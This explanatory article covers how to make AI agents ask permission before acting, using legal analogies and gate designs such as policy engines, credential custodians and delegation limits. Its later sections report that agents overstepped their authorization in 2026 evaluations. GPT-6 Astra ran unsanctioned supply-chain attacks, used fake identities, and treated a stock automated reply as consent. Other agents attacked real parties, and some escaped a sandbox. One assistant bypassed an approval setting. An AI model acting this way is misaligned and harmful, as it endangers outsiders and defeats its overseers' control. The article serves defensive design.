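# Enforcing Permission Requirements on AI Systems: Technical Gates, Verification and Precedents

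## What does it mean for an AI system to need permission to act?

An AI system needs permission to act when a rule forbids it to do certain things until an outside person or institution has agreed. People commonly work under such rules. In many companies, a clerk may prepare a large payment but may not send it until a manager has also signed. In computing, these rules matter most for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, rather than only producing text.

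Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. The difference matters little for questions of permission, since both definitions cover systems that can change something outside the conversation.

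The word "autonomy" causes more confusion because papers define it differently. In the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it means how independently an agent acts, so an agent that often pauses for approval has little of it. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an agent is autonomous only if nobody retains authority over the pursuit of its goals. By that definition, an agent that works alone for a week is not autonomous if its owner can revoke its authorization. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy from permission, so an actor may have permission to take part in an action but still have to wait for a human before the action goes ahead. It is safer to ask what an agent may do and whose consent it needs than to ask whether it is autonomous.

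The question became pressing in 2026 because companies were by then selling agents that could work in a user's files, online accounts and browser. Such an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can review them beforehand. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions and found none that fully combined little effort for the user, formally grounded rules and predictable enforcement. Developers also disclosed cases that year in which agents had exceeded their authorization.

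### Permission, bans, capability and liability

A permission-gated limit is a rule that forbids an actor from taking a class of actions unless an outside authority has consented beforehand. The actor may be an AI agent, a person, a company or a state. In law, this arrangement is called a permit. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) places permits on a spectrum between exemption, where no permission is needed, and prohibition, where none can be given. In between, the applicant needs permission and the agency has discretion to give it. For example, a permission-gated limit on payments by AI agents holds until the account holder agrees to them, while a flat ban would hold even if she wanted to allow them.

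A capability limit, such as a treaty that caps the size of an army, restricts what an actor is able to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates each agent on a five-step scale of what it can do and on another of what it may do. The capability rating sets only the maximum for the permission rating. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still seek approval, and they apply the scheme to a data-engineering agent that the company deliberately holds below its rated capability. Capability limits and permission requirements can overlap. A hospital that locks its drug cupboard and gives a senior nurse the key limits what a junior nurse can do, but that limit lifts when the senior nurse consents, unlike the cap on the army.

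Under a liability rule, an actor can proceed without permission and pay compensation afterwards. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) illustrates the difference with a house. A neighbour who wants the house must buy it at a price the owner accepts (a property rule). The government may take it against the owner's will and pay a value that the state determines (a liability rule). The law may also refuse to recognize any sale made while the owner is drunk (inalienability). Permission-gated limits resemble the property rule, and flat bans resemble inalienability. The parallel is imperfect because the homeowner sells consent for money, whereas an authority that guards against danger should base its decision on the danger.

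### The parts of a permission rule

A rule of this kind can have up to six parts. English law on protected trees has all of them except a gate.

The gated actions are the ones the rule covers. Under a Tree Preservation Order, these are cutting down, topping, lopping, uprooting, and wilful damage or destruction. The government's guidance, *Tree Preservation Orders and trees in conservation areas* (2014), adds that in the minister's view cutting roots also counts, which shows how quickly doubts arise about what such a list covers. Owners may not cause or permit the work either, so they cannot avoid the rule by hiring a contractor. For AI agents, Zheng and colleagues give weight to whether the action can be undone. A coding agent's changes to a repository are reversible, while commands to an industrial chemical process are not.

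The consenting authority is the person, institution or state whose consent the rule requires, in this case the local planning authority. Its consent must be in writing and may include conditions. If it refuses, the owner can appeal to the Secretary of State, according to Thanet District Council's *Works to protected trees*.

The gate is the technical or institutional mechanism that blocks a gated action until consent is given. There is no gate to stop an owner from cutting down his oak, because he has the saw and only the law restrains him. The clerk's payment has a gate if the bank will not release the money on one signature.

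A permission rule also has to settle what happens when the authority doesn't reply. In Thanet, the council has eight weeks to decide on a protected tree, and the owner may not cut until he has written consent. For other trees in a conservation area, the owner gives six weeks' notice and can go ahead if the council makes no order in that time. According to Rushcliffe Borough Council's *Trees in Conservation Areas*, such a notice is not an application for consent and the council cannot refuse it. Engineers call a gate fail-closed if it refuses whenever consent is missing, has expired or can't be checked. An agent that treats an unanswered message as a yes is, whatever its designers intended, following the conservation-area rule.

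Most rules make an exception for emergencies. Dead or dangerous trees in conservation areas are exempt from the six-week notice period, though Trafford Council's *Trees in conservation areas* requires owners to notify the council as soon as possible. Any such exception is weak because the actor usually decides whether there is an emergency. Thanet limits this discretion for protected trees by requiring a competent person to confirm the tree's condition and, where the risk is urgent, requiring the owner to send written notice before starting work.

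Finally, New Forest National Park Authority's *Trees in conservation areas* warns that working on trees without giving notice may lead to prosecution, a fine for each offence and, in some cases, a duty to replace the felled trees.

### Grant, approval and scope

An authority can consent once to a whole class of actions or separately to each action. Biber and Ruhl call these general and specific permits. For a general permit, the agency assesses the class of actions in advance, and anyone who qualifies may then proceed unless the agency withdraws approval. For a specific permit, the applicant submits the details and may not act until the agency has examined them. Biber and Ruhl argue that general permits make more sense where each act carries little risk, because both sides spend time and money on case-by-case review.

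The corresponding terms for AI agents are grant and approval. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as the delegation of part of a user's authority to an agent, under stated conditions and within the organization's policy. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. Scope is the set of actions, targets and tools that the agent has authority to use. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets. Zhou and Zhang also insist that the availability of a tool shows only that an agent can invoke it, not that the agent has authority to use it.

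Their main example is an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to a designated recipient. The assistant needs one permission to read the records and another to send them to an outside service for processing, because permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to transmit it. If the grant allows delivery to the partner firm's contact, the assistant may use a trusted directory to find that the contact is Alice, since this only settles a choice within the grant. But if a document it retrieves asks for a copy to go to Bob, complying would expand the grant, and the document doesn't gain the authority to do that just because the assistant has read it.

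How much permission a task needs therefore depends on how the agent decides to do it. Zhou and Zhang write A(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires and G for the permissions available under the current grant. Among the plans that are good enough for the task, the agent should look for one with

A(π) ⊆ G,

that is, one whose every requirement the grant already covers. Processing the records locally may satisfy this where the outside service would not. If the agent finds no such plan, it can propose a specific enlargement of the grant, negotiate a reduced result or ask for clarification.

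A grant of permission can also be used up. Suppose a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. Neither helper exceeds its own limit, but the user ends up with two items. The same thing happens if an agent repeats a purchase after a timeout when the first attempt had gone through. Ibrahim and Li want scope to narrow at every handover between agents, which is sensible, but catching either case also requires a shared count of purchases.

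### Prevention, deterrence and disposition

An actor may follow a permission rule because it lacks the means to act until it gets consent (prevention), because it expects to be caught and punished if it doesn't ask (deterrence), or because training or persuasion has made it inclined to ask (disposition). Criminal justice uses similar methods, which *The Institutional Logic of Preventive Crime* (Cuéllar, 2015) lists as incapacitation, deterrence and the shaping of social norms and preferences.

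Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, illustrates prevention with a fence around a reservoir and with a restaurant that may not open until it has passed a safety inspection. He considers prevention attractive when culprits are hard to catch or have little to lose, and when a barrier is cheap. Prevention requires the authority to know beforehand which acts are dangerous. It also requires a barrier without gaps, which is harder to build around everything a computer program might do than around a reservoir. Prevention can also be far too expensive, and Shavell gives the example of putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving.

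Deterrence leaves the actor able to break the rule. It relies on a breach being likely to be noticed and traced, and on the culprit having enough to lose. Shavell illustrates the last condition with an act that brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, which exceeds his benefit, so society would prefer that he refrain. If he pays only when harm occurs, the threat deters him only if he owns at least 500, because a tenth of 500 is 50. If he faces a certain fine of 100 for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough. Acting without consent is a breach whether or not it causes harm, so a permission rule can punish the act itself and thereby deter poorer actors than liability for harm can. But an AI agent usually owns nothing, so the fine has to fall on whoever runs it. Cheng (2006) argues more broadly that legislatures rely too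 much on punishment after the event, and that prohibitions need to be accompanied by structural laws that confine behavior.

An employer relies on disposition when she tells a new assistant to check with her before ordering anything expensive. The instruction takes little effort to give and can cover purchases that neither of them thought to list. But it works only if the assistant understood it, recognizes when it applies, and doesn't let somebody talk him out of it. One of the enforcement methods that Michael and Roesner catalogue amounts to disposition alone, since the system has no known mechanism and depends on the agent's best-effort compliance. Ibrahim and Li consider instructions to the model unreliable once an agent has powerful tools, because outside content can redirect it. They want the limits built into the surrounding system. An intermediate design has the form of a gate, but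 a second AI model judges whether each action complies, so the gate is only as dependable as that model's judgment.

### The agent and its operator

A permission rule can bind an AI agent or its operator, the company or state that runs it. For example, an agent might need the account holder's approval to pay out more than £500, while the company running it might need a regulator's consent to raise or remove that limit. The agent can comply fully with the first rule even if the company breaks the second. The two are easy to confuse because a company's announcement that its agents ask before acting sounds like a promise that they will keep asking.

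The ExxonMobil scheme sets rules for agents. The company assesses the risk with its own questionnaires, decides how much independence to allow, and can change that level later without any new finding about the agent's abilities. Zheng and colleagues state that accountability rests with the organization that delegates the authority. This arrangement is probably enough for much office software, since the company bears much of the loss when its own agent makes a mistake.

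A permission gate that the operator can remove is not sufficient when the harm would fall on outsiders and the operator gains by removing it. Operators are tempted to do so because asking for permission is tiresome. Four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested relied at least some of the time on prompts that ask the user to decide, and the researchers consider the burden on users a serious drawback. They also found that these products let users change their permission policies over time, which they regard as a strength. This is a strength for a user protecting her own data, but it means that a third party is protected only as long as the people under the limit want to keep it. For example, a shopkeeper who has told her bank to require two signatures can cancel the instruction with a letter. If her lender made the two signatures a condition of the loan, she needs the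 lender's consent to cancel, and without that condition the signature rule would have no value to the lender.

The ways of enforcing a rule also change with the level. A software lock may stop the agent, but it does not stop an operator who holds the key and can install different software. An authority can prevent the operator from acting only if someone else controls something the operator needs. Otherwise the authority must rely on deterrence or the operator's good faith. Deterrence depends on verification, which means gathering evidence to confirm that another party is keeping a rule. A regulator can demand such evidence from a company and fine it for violations. But no ordinary regulator has authority over a state that runs agents for its own armed forces, so permission may have to come from another state or a body set up by several states.

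## How can software hold an action back until consent arrives?

Software can hold an action back if an agent cannot carry it out alone and must send each request to a separate program that checks it first. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, called such a program a reference monitor. Every attempt by a user or program to read or change a file on the computer has to pass through it.

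A reference monitor must meet three requirements. The computer must invoke it for every request, so that none reaches a file by another path. Anyone whose requests it checks must be unable to tamper with it or with the records it relies on. And it must be small enough for people to confirm, by analysis and testing, that it works.

The reference monitor in Windows NT and its successors checks whether a user's account may open a file, so it doesn't stop an agent working under its owner's account from opening any file the owner could. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a research platform on which coding agents run under the scientist's own identity, which is attached to any job they send to the shared computers. The facility can therefore trace each job to a person and limit the agent to that person's privileges. But the attached identity doesn't show that the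 scientist agreed to the job, so the platform adds approval controls for actions that change something.

### From a proposal to an action

A language model produces only text. When an agent pays an invoice, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with particular inputs, such as the account to pay and the amount. Ordinary software then reads the request and runs the function. A gate fits between the model's request and the running of the function. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) recommends a design in which the model only proposes actions, and a control layer outside the model authorizes and executes them.

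The control layer contains a policy engine, a program that checks the tool call against a list of rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "escalate". "Allow" lets the call run. "Deny" blocks it, and Song adds that the agent may not try for the same result through another tool or another agent. On "escalate", the software stops, saves its place in the task and sends the question to a person. Song wants developers to test routinely that the software stops before anything outside the system has changed, and that the task resumes correctly after either a yes or a no. The rules are sensible, but the evidence for them is two illustrative cases and no controlled experiment.

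The gate must also be the only holder of the secret that the action requires, such as a password or an API key (a code that a program sends to an online service to prove whom it acts for). Most current agent software keeps the key in the agent's own working environment, which *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls "authorization by exposure". An agent that holds the key can reuse it later for another purpose without going through the gate, and so can anyone who steals it. *SUDP* cites an audit that found that 520 of 17,022 add-on skills for agents leaked credentials.

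In a protocol by Yu and colleagues, a separate program called the custodian keeps the secret encrypted. The agent describes the operation it wants. The user reviews the description and signs an approval on her own device, and this approval carries the key that the custodian needs to decrypt the secret. The custodian then performs that one operation and passes only the result to the agent. An attacker who has taken over the agent completely can still only propose operations. The protocol itself adds less than a millisecond to each call. Yu and colleagues prove that it has six of the seven security properties they define, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, secrecy of the custodian's memory while it is using the secret, requires special hardware.

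### The authorization function

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, writes the gate's decision as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

The table explains the symbols, using an agent that buys supplies for a dental practice.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the dental practice |
|---|---|---|
| T | The tool call, with its name, parameters and context | Pay $180 to a glove supplier |
| P | The agent's "passport", a signed record of its identity, the kinds of action open to it, its limits and how well verified it is | The agent may make payments of up to $500 each |
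| Π | The policy pack, a set of rules for that kind of action | Deny if the amount exceeds the limit in the passport |
| D | The decision: ALLOW, DENY or ESCALATE | ALLOW |
| L | A signed log entry with the agent, the call, the decision and the time | A record of the payment and the decision at 9:14 |

The passport is a grant in a form that software can check. Uchibeke requires the function to have five properties:

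- **Determinism:** the same T, P and Π always produce the same D, so no language model can take part in the decision.
- **Completeness:** every valid combination of inputs produces a decision.
- **Fail-closed:** D is DENY if the passport is invalid, expired or suspended, or if the policy is unavailable.
- **Non-bypassability:** T cannot execute unless D is ALLOW.
- **Auditability:** every decision produces a signed L.

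The algorithm makes its checks in a fixed order. It denies the call if the passport is inactive or doesn't list this kind of action, if no policy exists for that action, or if the agent's level of verification is too low. It then checks the policy's rules one at a time and denies the call if any of them forbids it. If the call passes every check, the algorithm escalates it when the passport carries a flag requiring approval, and otherwise returns ALLOW. The rules can only compare numbers and look things up in finite lists. A policy typically has three to eight rules, so a person can read all of it, much as Anderson's requirement of smallness demands.

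The algorithm cannot secure non-bypassability, however, because anyone who controls the agent framework, the larger program in which the model runs, can skip the gate. Uchibeke has to assume that the framework calls the gate before every action. Operators can also choose to let calls through when the authorization service is down, although the log records that choice.

Uchibeke, who founded the company that runs the reference version of this gate, tested it in a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%), and under the strictest policy none of 879 did. However, Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as one with no permitted capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, and a gate that refuses everything will stop every attack. (Another passage suggests that this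 policy allowed transfers to listed recipients.) The contest does show that people who had persuaded the model still couldn't change what the gate allowed. It is weaker evidence about a gate that has to let honest payments through, as a purchasing agent's would.

### A payment of 1,200 dollars

Suppose the dental practice wants its agent to pay up to $500 without asking and to consult the practice manager about anything larger. Uchibeke's published algorithm cannot express this. If the passport sets a limit of $500, the algorithm denies a $1,200 payment instead of escalating it. Turning on the approval flag makes it escalate every permitted payment, even one of $10. The reference software doesn't yet implement escalation and leaves it to the application. The practice therefore needs a rule with three bands: allow payments up to $500, escalate those above $500 and up to perhaps $5,000, and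 deny anything higher.

On Tuesday at 10:00 the practice's air compressor fails, and the agent finds a replacement at a firm called Northgate. It proposes a call to pay $1,200 to Northgate's account ending in 4471, against invoice 2207. The gate checks that the passport is active and covers payments, and finds that the amount falls in the middle band. It returns ESCALATE, writes a log entry and holds the call. The agent can't make the payment itself because only the gate has the bank credential.

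The manager now sees the payee, the amount and the invoice number on her phone. These details should come from the held call, since a summary by the agent might omit or misstate them. She approves at 10:10, and her phone signs a record that lists the account, the amount and the invoice. The approval works once and expires at 10:40. In the protocol of Yu and colleagues, her signature covers a hash of the operation, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. It also covers a fresh value from the custodian, so that no one can reuse an old approval.

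The gate compares the next call it receives with this record. Each row of the table shows one way events might continue.

| Call that reaches the gate | Time | Comparison with the approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 to account 4471 | 10:12 | Everything matches | The gate pays and marks the approval as used |
| $1,200 to account 9038 | 10:12 | The payee differs | Refusal |
| $1,250 to account 4471 | 10:12 | The amount differs | Refusal |
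| $1,200 to account 4471 | 10:45 | The approval has expired | Refusal |
| $1,200 to account 4471, after the gate has already paid | 10:20 | The approval is used up | Refusal |

The payee might change because the agent read an email at 10:11 saying that Northgate had moved to another bank. The new account differs from the one the manager approved, so her approval doesn't cover the call, and the gate doesn't need to determine whether the email is genuine. The agent can submit a new request, and the manager can phone Northgate before she answers. If she had approved only "the compressor purchase", the gate would have had no approved account number to check the new one against.

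Banks already use confirmations of this sort, and Yu and colleagues regard them as the closest precedent. But a bank's customer deals directly with an app that the bank trusts, while in this scheme an agent comes between the person and the payment. The scheme also assumes that the manager reads what she approves, which people do not always do.

The limits she approved must also survive translation into the credentials and checks that carry them out. The assistant in Zhou and Zhang's report example may send its summary only to Alice. If the system turns this policy into a credential with general permission to send mail, the mail server can check the credential correctly and still let the agent write to Bob. Their condition for avoiding this, in simplified notation, is

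E(C) ⊆ R,

where C stands for the credentials and checks in force, E(C) for all the effects they let through, and R for the effects that the approved policy permits. Blocking something that R permits costs useful work, but letting through anything outside R breaks the rule.

### Twenty-one proposals and five products

The practice's rule was easy to write because payments are measured in dollars. A rule about which emails an agent may answer is harder to write, and the right rule differs from one user to the next. The 21 systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed between April and early June 2026 all try to let users set such rules. Twelve were preprints, eight had passed peer review, and one was open-source software without a paper.

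Michael and Roesner trace each permission through three stages. Specification is how the user states what she wants. She may write it in ordinary language, pick from a menu such as "always", "once" and "never", fill in structured rules, or write a program. Some systems require no input from her at this stage. Derivation is how her statement becomes the rules that the software applies. The software may use her choices directly or translate them by a fixed procedure. Alternatively, an AI model may translate them or predict the rules from her request. Enforcement is how the system detects violations while the agent is working. It may rely on conventional code, model-written code, a model's judgment, or asking the user each time.

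A mistake in deriving the permission requirements can make good enforcement useless. If a model wrongly predicts that the dental practice would accept any payment under $5,000, even flawless enforcement code will pay for the compressor without asking anyone.

Each of the three aims that none of the systems fully combined is common on its own. Twelve systems try to spare the user effort, eleven base their specifications on formal methods, which give each rule an exact meaning, and twelve enforce their rules deterministically. The first two aims are in tension, since ordinary language is easy to write partly because it leaves meanings open. But the gap may be narrower than Michael and Roesner's summary suggests, because their own lists place one system, FORGE, under all three aims. Its users write policies in ordinary language, which it expresses in a formal logic language and enforces deterministically.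 The finding seems to depend on how strictly one reads "fully".

Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct. The designers of FORGE and another system, *f*-secure, formally analyzed their architectures but did not verify the software. Michael and Roesner argue that such proofs are worth the effort because enforcement code is a small part of an agent, and a guarantee about that part would hold even if much of the rest were unreliable. This is the benefit that a small reference monitor is supposed to provide. Six of the proposals also don't specify which attacks or errors they are meant to withstand, so it is hard to say what would count as success.

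### A second model as the reviewer

Some companies let a second AI model decide on requests in the user's place, so that users see fewer prompts. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Anthropic's Claude and Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT in chat mode and ChatGPT in agent mode. Codex offers this kind of automatic review, but it is off by default. Users who turn it on must use it for every tool in the session.

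Claude disclosed less about its automatic reviewer. It offered three settings for each permission, "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had chosen the setting that was supposed to require approval and could not turn off the automatic review without giving up the tool. Companies update these products often, so the details may have changed.

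A model used as a reviewer can catch problems that no rule mentions. It might flag an email to a supplier that has a patient's X-ray attached, which a rule about payments would miss. But the text that misled the agent may also mislead the reviewer, and nobody can check a large model as they could check eight short rules. How much this matters depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. In one of Michael and Roesner's trials, ChatGPT's safety check blocked an email that they had worded to look like an attack. A reviewer that can only add refusals to those of a deterministic gate may block useful work, but it can't expand the agent's authority. If the reviewer can approve actions, it takes the place of the person whose consent the rule requires.

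### Actions that never reach the gate

A gate checks only the requests that reach it. Uchibeke's gate covers tool calls, so if an agent may run programs, the gate checks the request to start a program but not everything the program does afterwards. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT could reach the same Gmail mailbox in two modes. In chat mode, it needed the user's approval for every action that fell under a permission. In agent mode, where it operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and it opened Gmail freely.

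The remedy is to close the other routes. Moving the credential from the agent to the gate closes one. A sandbox, an environment that restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, closes many more because its limits apply to any program the agent starts. The ceLLMate system applies the same idea to browsers by checking the web requests that leave them. Uchibeke reports that it blocked all 12 simulated attacks in its test, which is encouraging, but the test was very small.

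However, a sandbox cannot replace the gate. Uchibeke gives the example of an agent with a limit of $100 per payment that tries to charge $500. The sandbox permits traffic to the payment service and does not enforce the limit, so the charge goes through. The dental practice would need both, and it would still have to look for routes that neither covers. For example, if a supplier's website has the practice's card on file, an agent that can log in there can spend money without the bank credential.

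Zhou and Zhang point out that a route can also open later, when a tool begins to forward data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. They propose "effect contracts", which list what each tool may read, send and change, so that software can compare the list with the policy before a call runs. Someone has to keep these lists up to date, and the check will miss any effect that a list omits.

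### Small steps that add up

If an agent may spend up to $500 at a time, a gate that checks each payment separately will let it spend $1,200 in three payments of $400. Uchibeke acknowledges that the first version of his gate evaluates each call independently. The sample passport in his paper includes a daily cap of $25,000, but the rules may use only the call and the passport, so they cannot add up the day's payments unless something supplies the running total. A draft of the next version keeps such totals over a moving time window.

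With a cumulative limit, the gate allows a payment only if

s + h + a ≤ B,

where s is the sum already spent in the period, h the sum on hold for payments still under way, a the new amount and B the budget. If the practice sets B at $1,000 a week, the first two payments of $400 bring s to $800. The third would bring the total to $1,200, so the gate escalates it. The held sum matters when several agents share a budget. Zhou and Zhang stress that checking the balance and reserving the money must be a single indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could both find $400 left and both spend it.

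If the bank doesn't reply, the gate should keep the money on hold until it confirms whether the payment went through. Ordinary payment software gives each payment a number and reuses that number when it tries again, so the bank can recognize a duplicate. An agent that gets no reply may instead make a new plan, such as using a different supplier or placing two smaller orders, and the bank cannot tell that these replace the earlier purchase.

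Budgets suit things that people can count, so they don't suit information well. An agent may be allowed to read the practice's appointment list and to write to suppliers, but not to tell a supplier who the patients are. Each permitted step is harmless alone, but together they can reveal this. The usual solution is information-flow control, in which the software attaches a label such as "confidential" to data and keeps it on every summary and calculation made from that data. The gate checks the label before anything is sent out. This works as long as the labels are right. Someone also has to decide when to remove a label, since a supplier may legitimately need a patient's measurements to make a crown.

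### Authority that grows as agents delegate

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, and their combined authority can exceed what the user gave to any of them. Suppose the purchasing agent, which has a $500 limit, asks the practice's equipment agent, which may spend up to $2,000 on repairs, to buy the compressor. If the gate checks only the agent that makes the call, it allows the $1,200 purchase, even though the purchasing agent had no authority to make it.

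Song's rule prevents this. The actions open to an agent that receives a task must satisfy

A(helper) ⊆ A(delegator) ∩ A(user),

so they must lie within what the delegating agent may do and also within what the original user may do. The equipment agent keeps its $2,000 for its own work but has only $500 when it acts for the purchasing agent. The control layer works this out at every handover. It doesn't rely on the delegating agent's account of its own authority. An agent or program that another agent creates during a task starts with no privileges of its own.

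OAuth, the standard way of delegating authority online, fits such chains poorly. It lets a person give an application limited access to an account without revealing her password, by issuing a token that lists what the application may do. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, and that a chain of agents would need a token nested inside a token at each step. They prefer to treat each delegation as a contract with conditions, such as expiry after ten seconds, which the software checks again at every request. CAPMAS, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang review, instead keeps tokens but lets a holder add restrictions that nobody can remove. The cryptography guarantees only that authority doesn't grow as agents pass it on. If a model chose too broad a scope at the start, every later agent can inherit the excess.

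Narrowing doesn't replace the shared budget, and it doesn't solve the problem of withdrawing consent once several agents are at work. In a scheme called VERA, an agent that serves two departments keeps its access when one of them withdraws, as long as the other still authorizes it. Withdrawal can stop future requests but may not undo those already submitted. If the manager cancels the agent's authority after it has submitted the payment to Northgate, Zhou and Zhang's analysis implies that she also has to call the bank.

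## Do AI agents stay within their authorization when they are only told to?

In most of the runs researchers examined in 2026, AI agents stayed within the limits in their instructions. But on hard tasks some agents broke those limits often, and several did so on real systems. This matters even to a company that has installed gates, because only the agent's disposition keeps it within its scope on any route the gates miss.

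Much of the evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, in which researchers ask an agent to break into a practice network. The instructions list the computers the agent may attack, and only that list distinguishes a permitted attack from a breach of authorization. These exercises probably make agents look worse than ordinary work would, because the tasks are very hard and testers often switch off the filters that block hacking.

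### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated exercise

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the model attacked outsiders to finish an exercise. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the victim uses.

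The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns. Each scenario gave the agent a difficult hacking challenge, a list of the networks it could attack, and an internet connection that somebody seemed to have left on by accident. Most scenarios opened with a summary of earlier work, all of which had failed. A second AI model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, made up the result of every command, so nothing outside the test was at risk. In a typical run that ended in an attack, the agent came up with the idea of a supply-chain attack itself, as the summary's suggested next steps did not include one.

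GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The older GPT-5.5 never did, but it faced fewer scenarios. GPT-6 Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers, and it posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

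The model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on which situations tend to produce such behavior, so the 29.2% is not the chance that GPT-6 Astra will misbehave in an office. Within the exercise, the figure may be too low because some runs used up their budget while the agent was stuck at an earlier stage.

AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters that would probably have blocked much of this activity. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the released product would do. Switching the filters off was still the right way to measure the agent's own tendency to stay within its authorization, because with them on, it would be hard to tell whether the agent had held back or a filter had stopped it.

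A more serious caveat is that the agent often suspected it was in a simulation. It correctly pointed out errors in the invented computer output, and it sometimes said it was attacking because the target wasn't real. An agent that believes nobody can get hurt may behave worse than it otherwise would, so this suspicion could explain some of the attacks and part of the increase between models. Souly and colleagues still find the behavior concerning. The agent sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It also claimed to find errors that did not exist. In one case it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters. The researchers think it possible that the agent was using such claims to justify an attack that had another cause. The attack broke the instructions whether or not the target was real.

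### One added sentence

The standard instructions listed the networks in scope and left out the public internet. In some of its written reasoning, the agent relied on this omission to argue that nobody had explicitly forbidden the attack. The researchers therefore took the ten scenarios that had produced the most breaches in early testing and added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope."

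Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%), a large effect for a ten-word sentence. Under that sentence, silence counts as a refusal, as it does with a fail-closed gate in software. But 49 runs are too few to estimate the remaining rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 19%, and the true uncertainty is greater because the runs came from only ten scenarios.

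Clearer wording helps when an agent has misread its limits, but less when it understands them and goes ahead anyway. Under the standard instructions, GPT-6 Astra also attacked some targets that it had already classified as out of scope in its own reasoning. It wrote, for example, that the attack would be harmless or that no other route was left.

### Asking, and taking any reply as a yes

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action at least once in 82% of runs. Test software, not a person, replied to every question with the stock message "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", a common default for agents that run unattended. In 44% of runs the agent treated this message as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

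GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, was the most likely of the three to ask, but also the most likely to attack without permission. A developer who counted only the requests would have thought it the most careful.

The stock message named no action and no target, so a gate that compares each call with a recorded approval would not have accepted it. An agent that decides for itself what counts as consent can treat a vague reply as permission. Developers could at least change the stock message to say that nobody is available and that the agent has no new permission. This would remove one excuse, but it would not have prevented the attacks that GPT-6 Astra made without asking anyone.

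### 122 runs on the live internet

AISI had already seen similar behavior outside a simulation. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which seven models tried to break into two practice networks. AISI had allowed internet access, partly so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

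The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and took 17 of the 19 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models had no breaches in a combined 44 runs. These rates are rough because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

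Flaws in the instructions contributed to this behavior. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not tell the agents how they could use the internet. AISI lists this omission as a contributing factor and says the need for such an instruction had not been clear with models that had alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. However, agents went outside the exercise in some runs even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it as intended.

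### How the breaches came to light

A technical gate logs a payment it refuses, but nothing comparable happens when an agent ignores an instruction in its prompt, so someone has to discover the breach by other means. At AISI, unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but general security monitoring didn't flag unusual traffic until July 28. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

OpenAI took longer in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents were running without their usual safeguards and escaped from a sandbox through a software vulnerability. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to July 11–13. The company worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face made the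 breach public.

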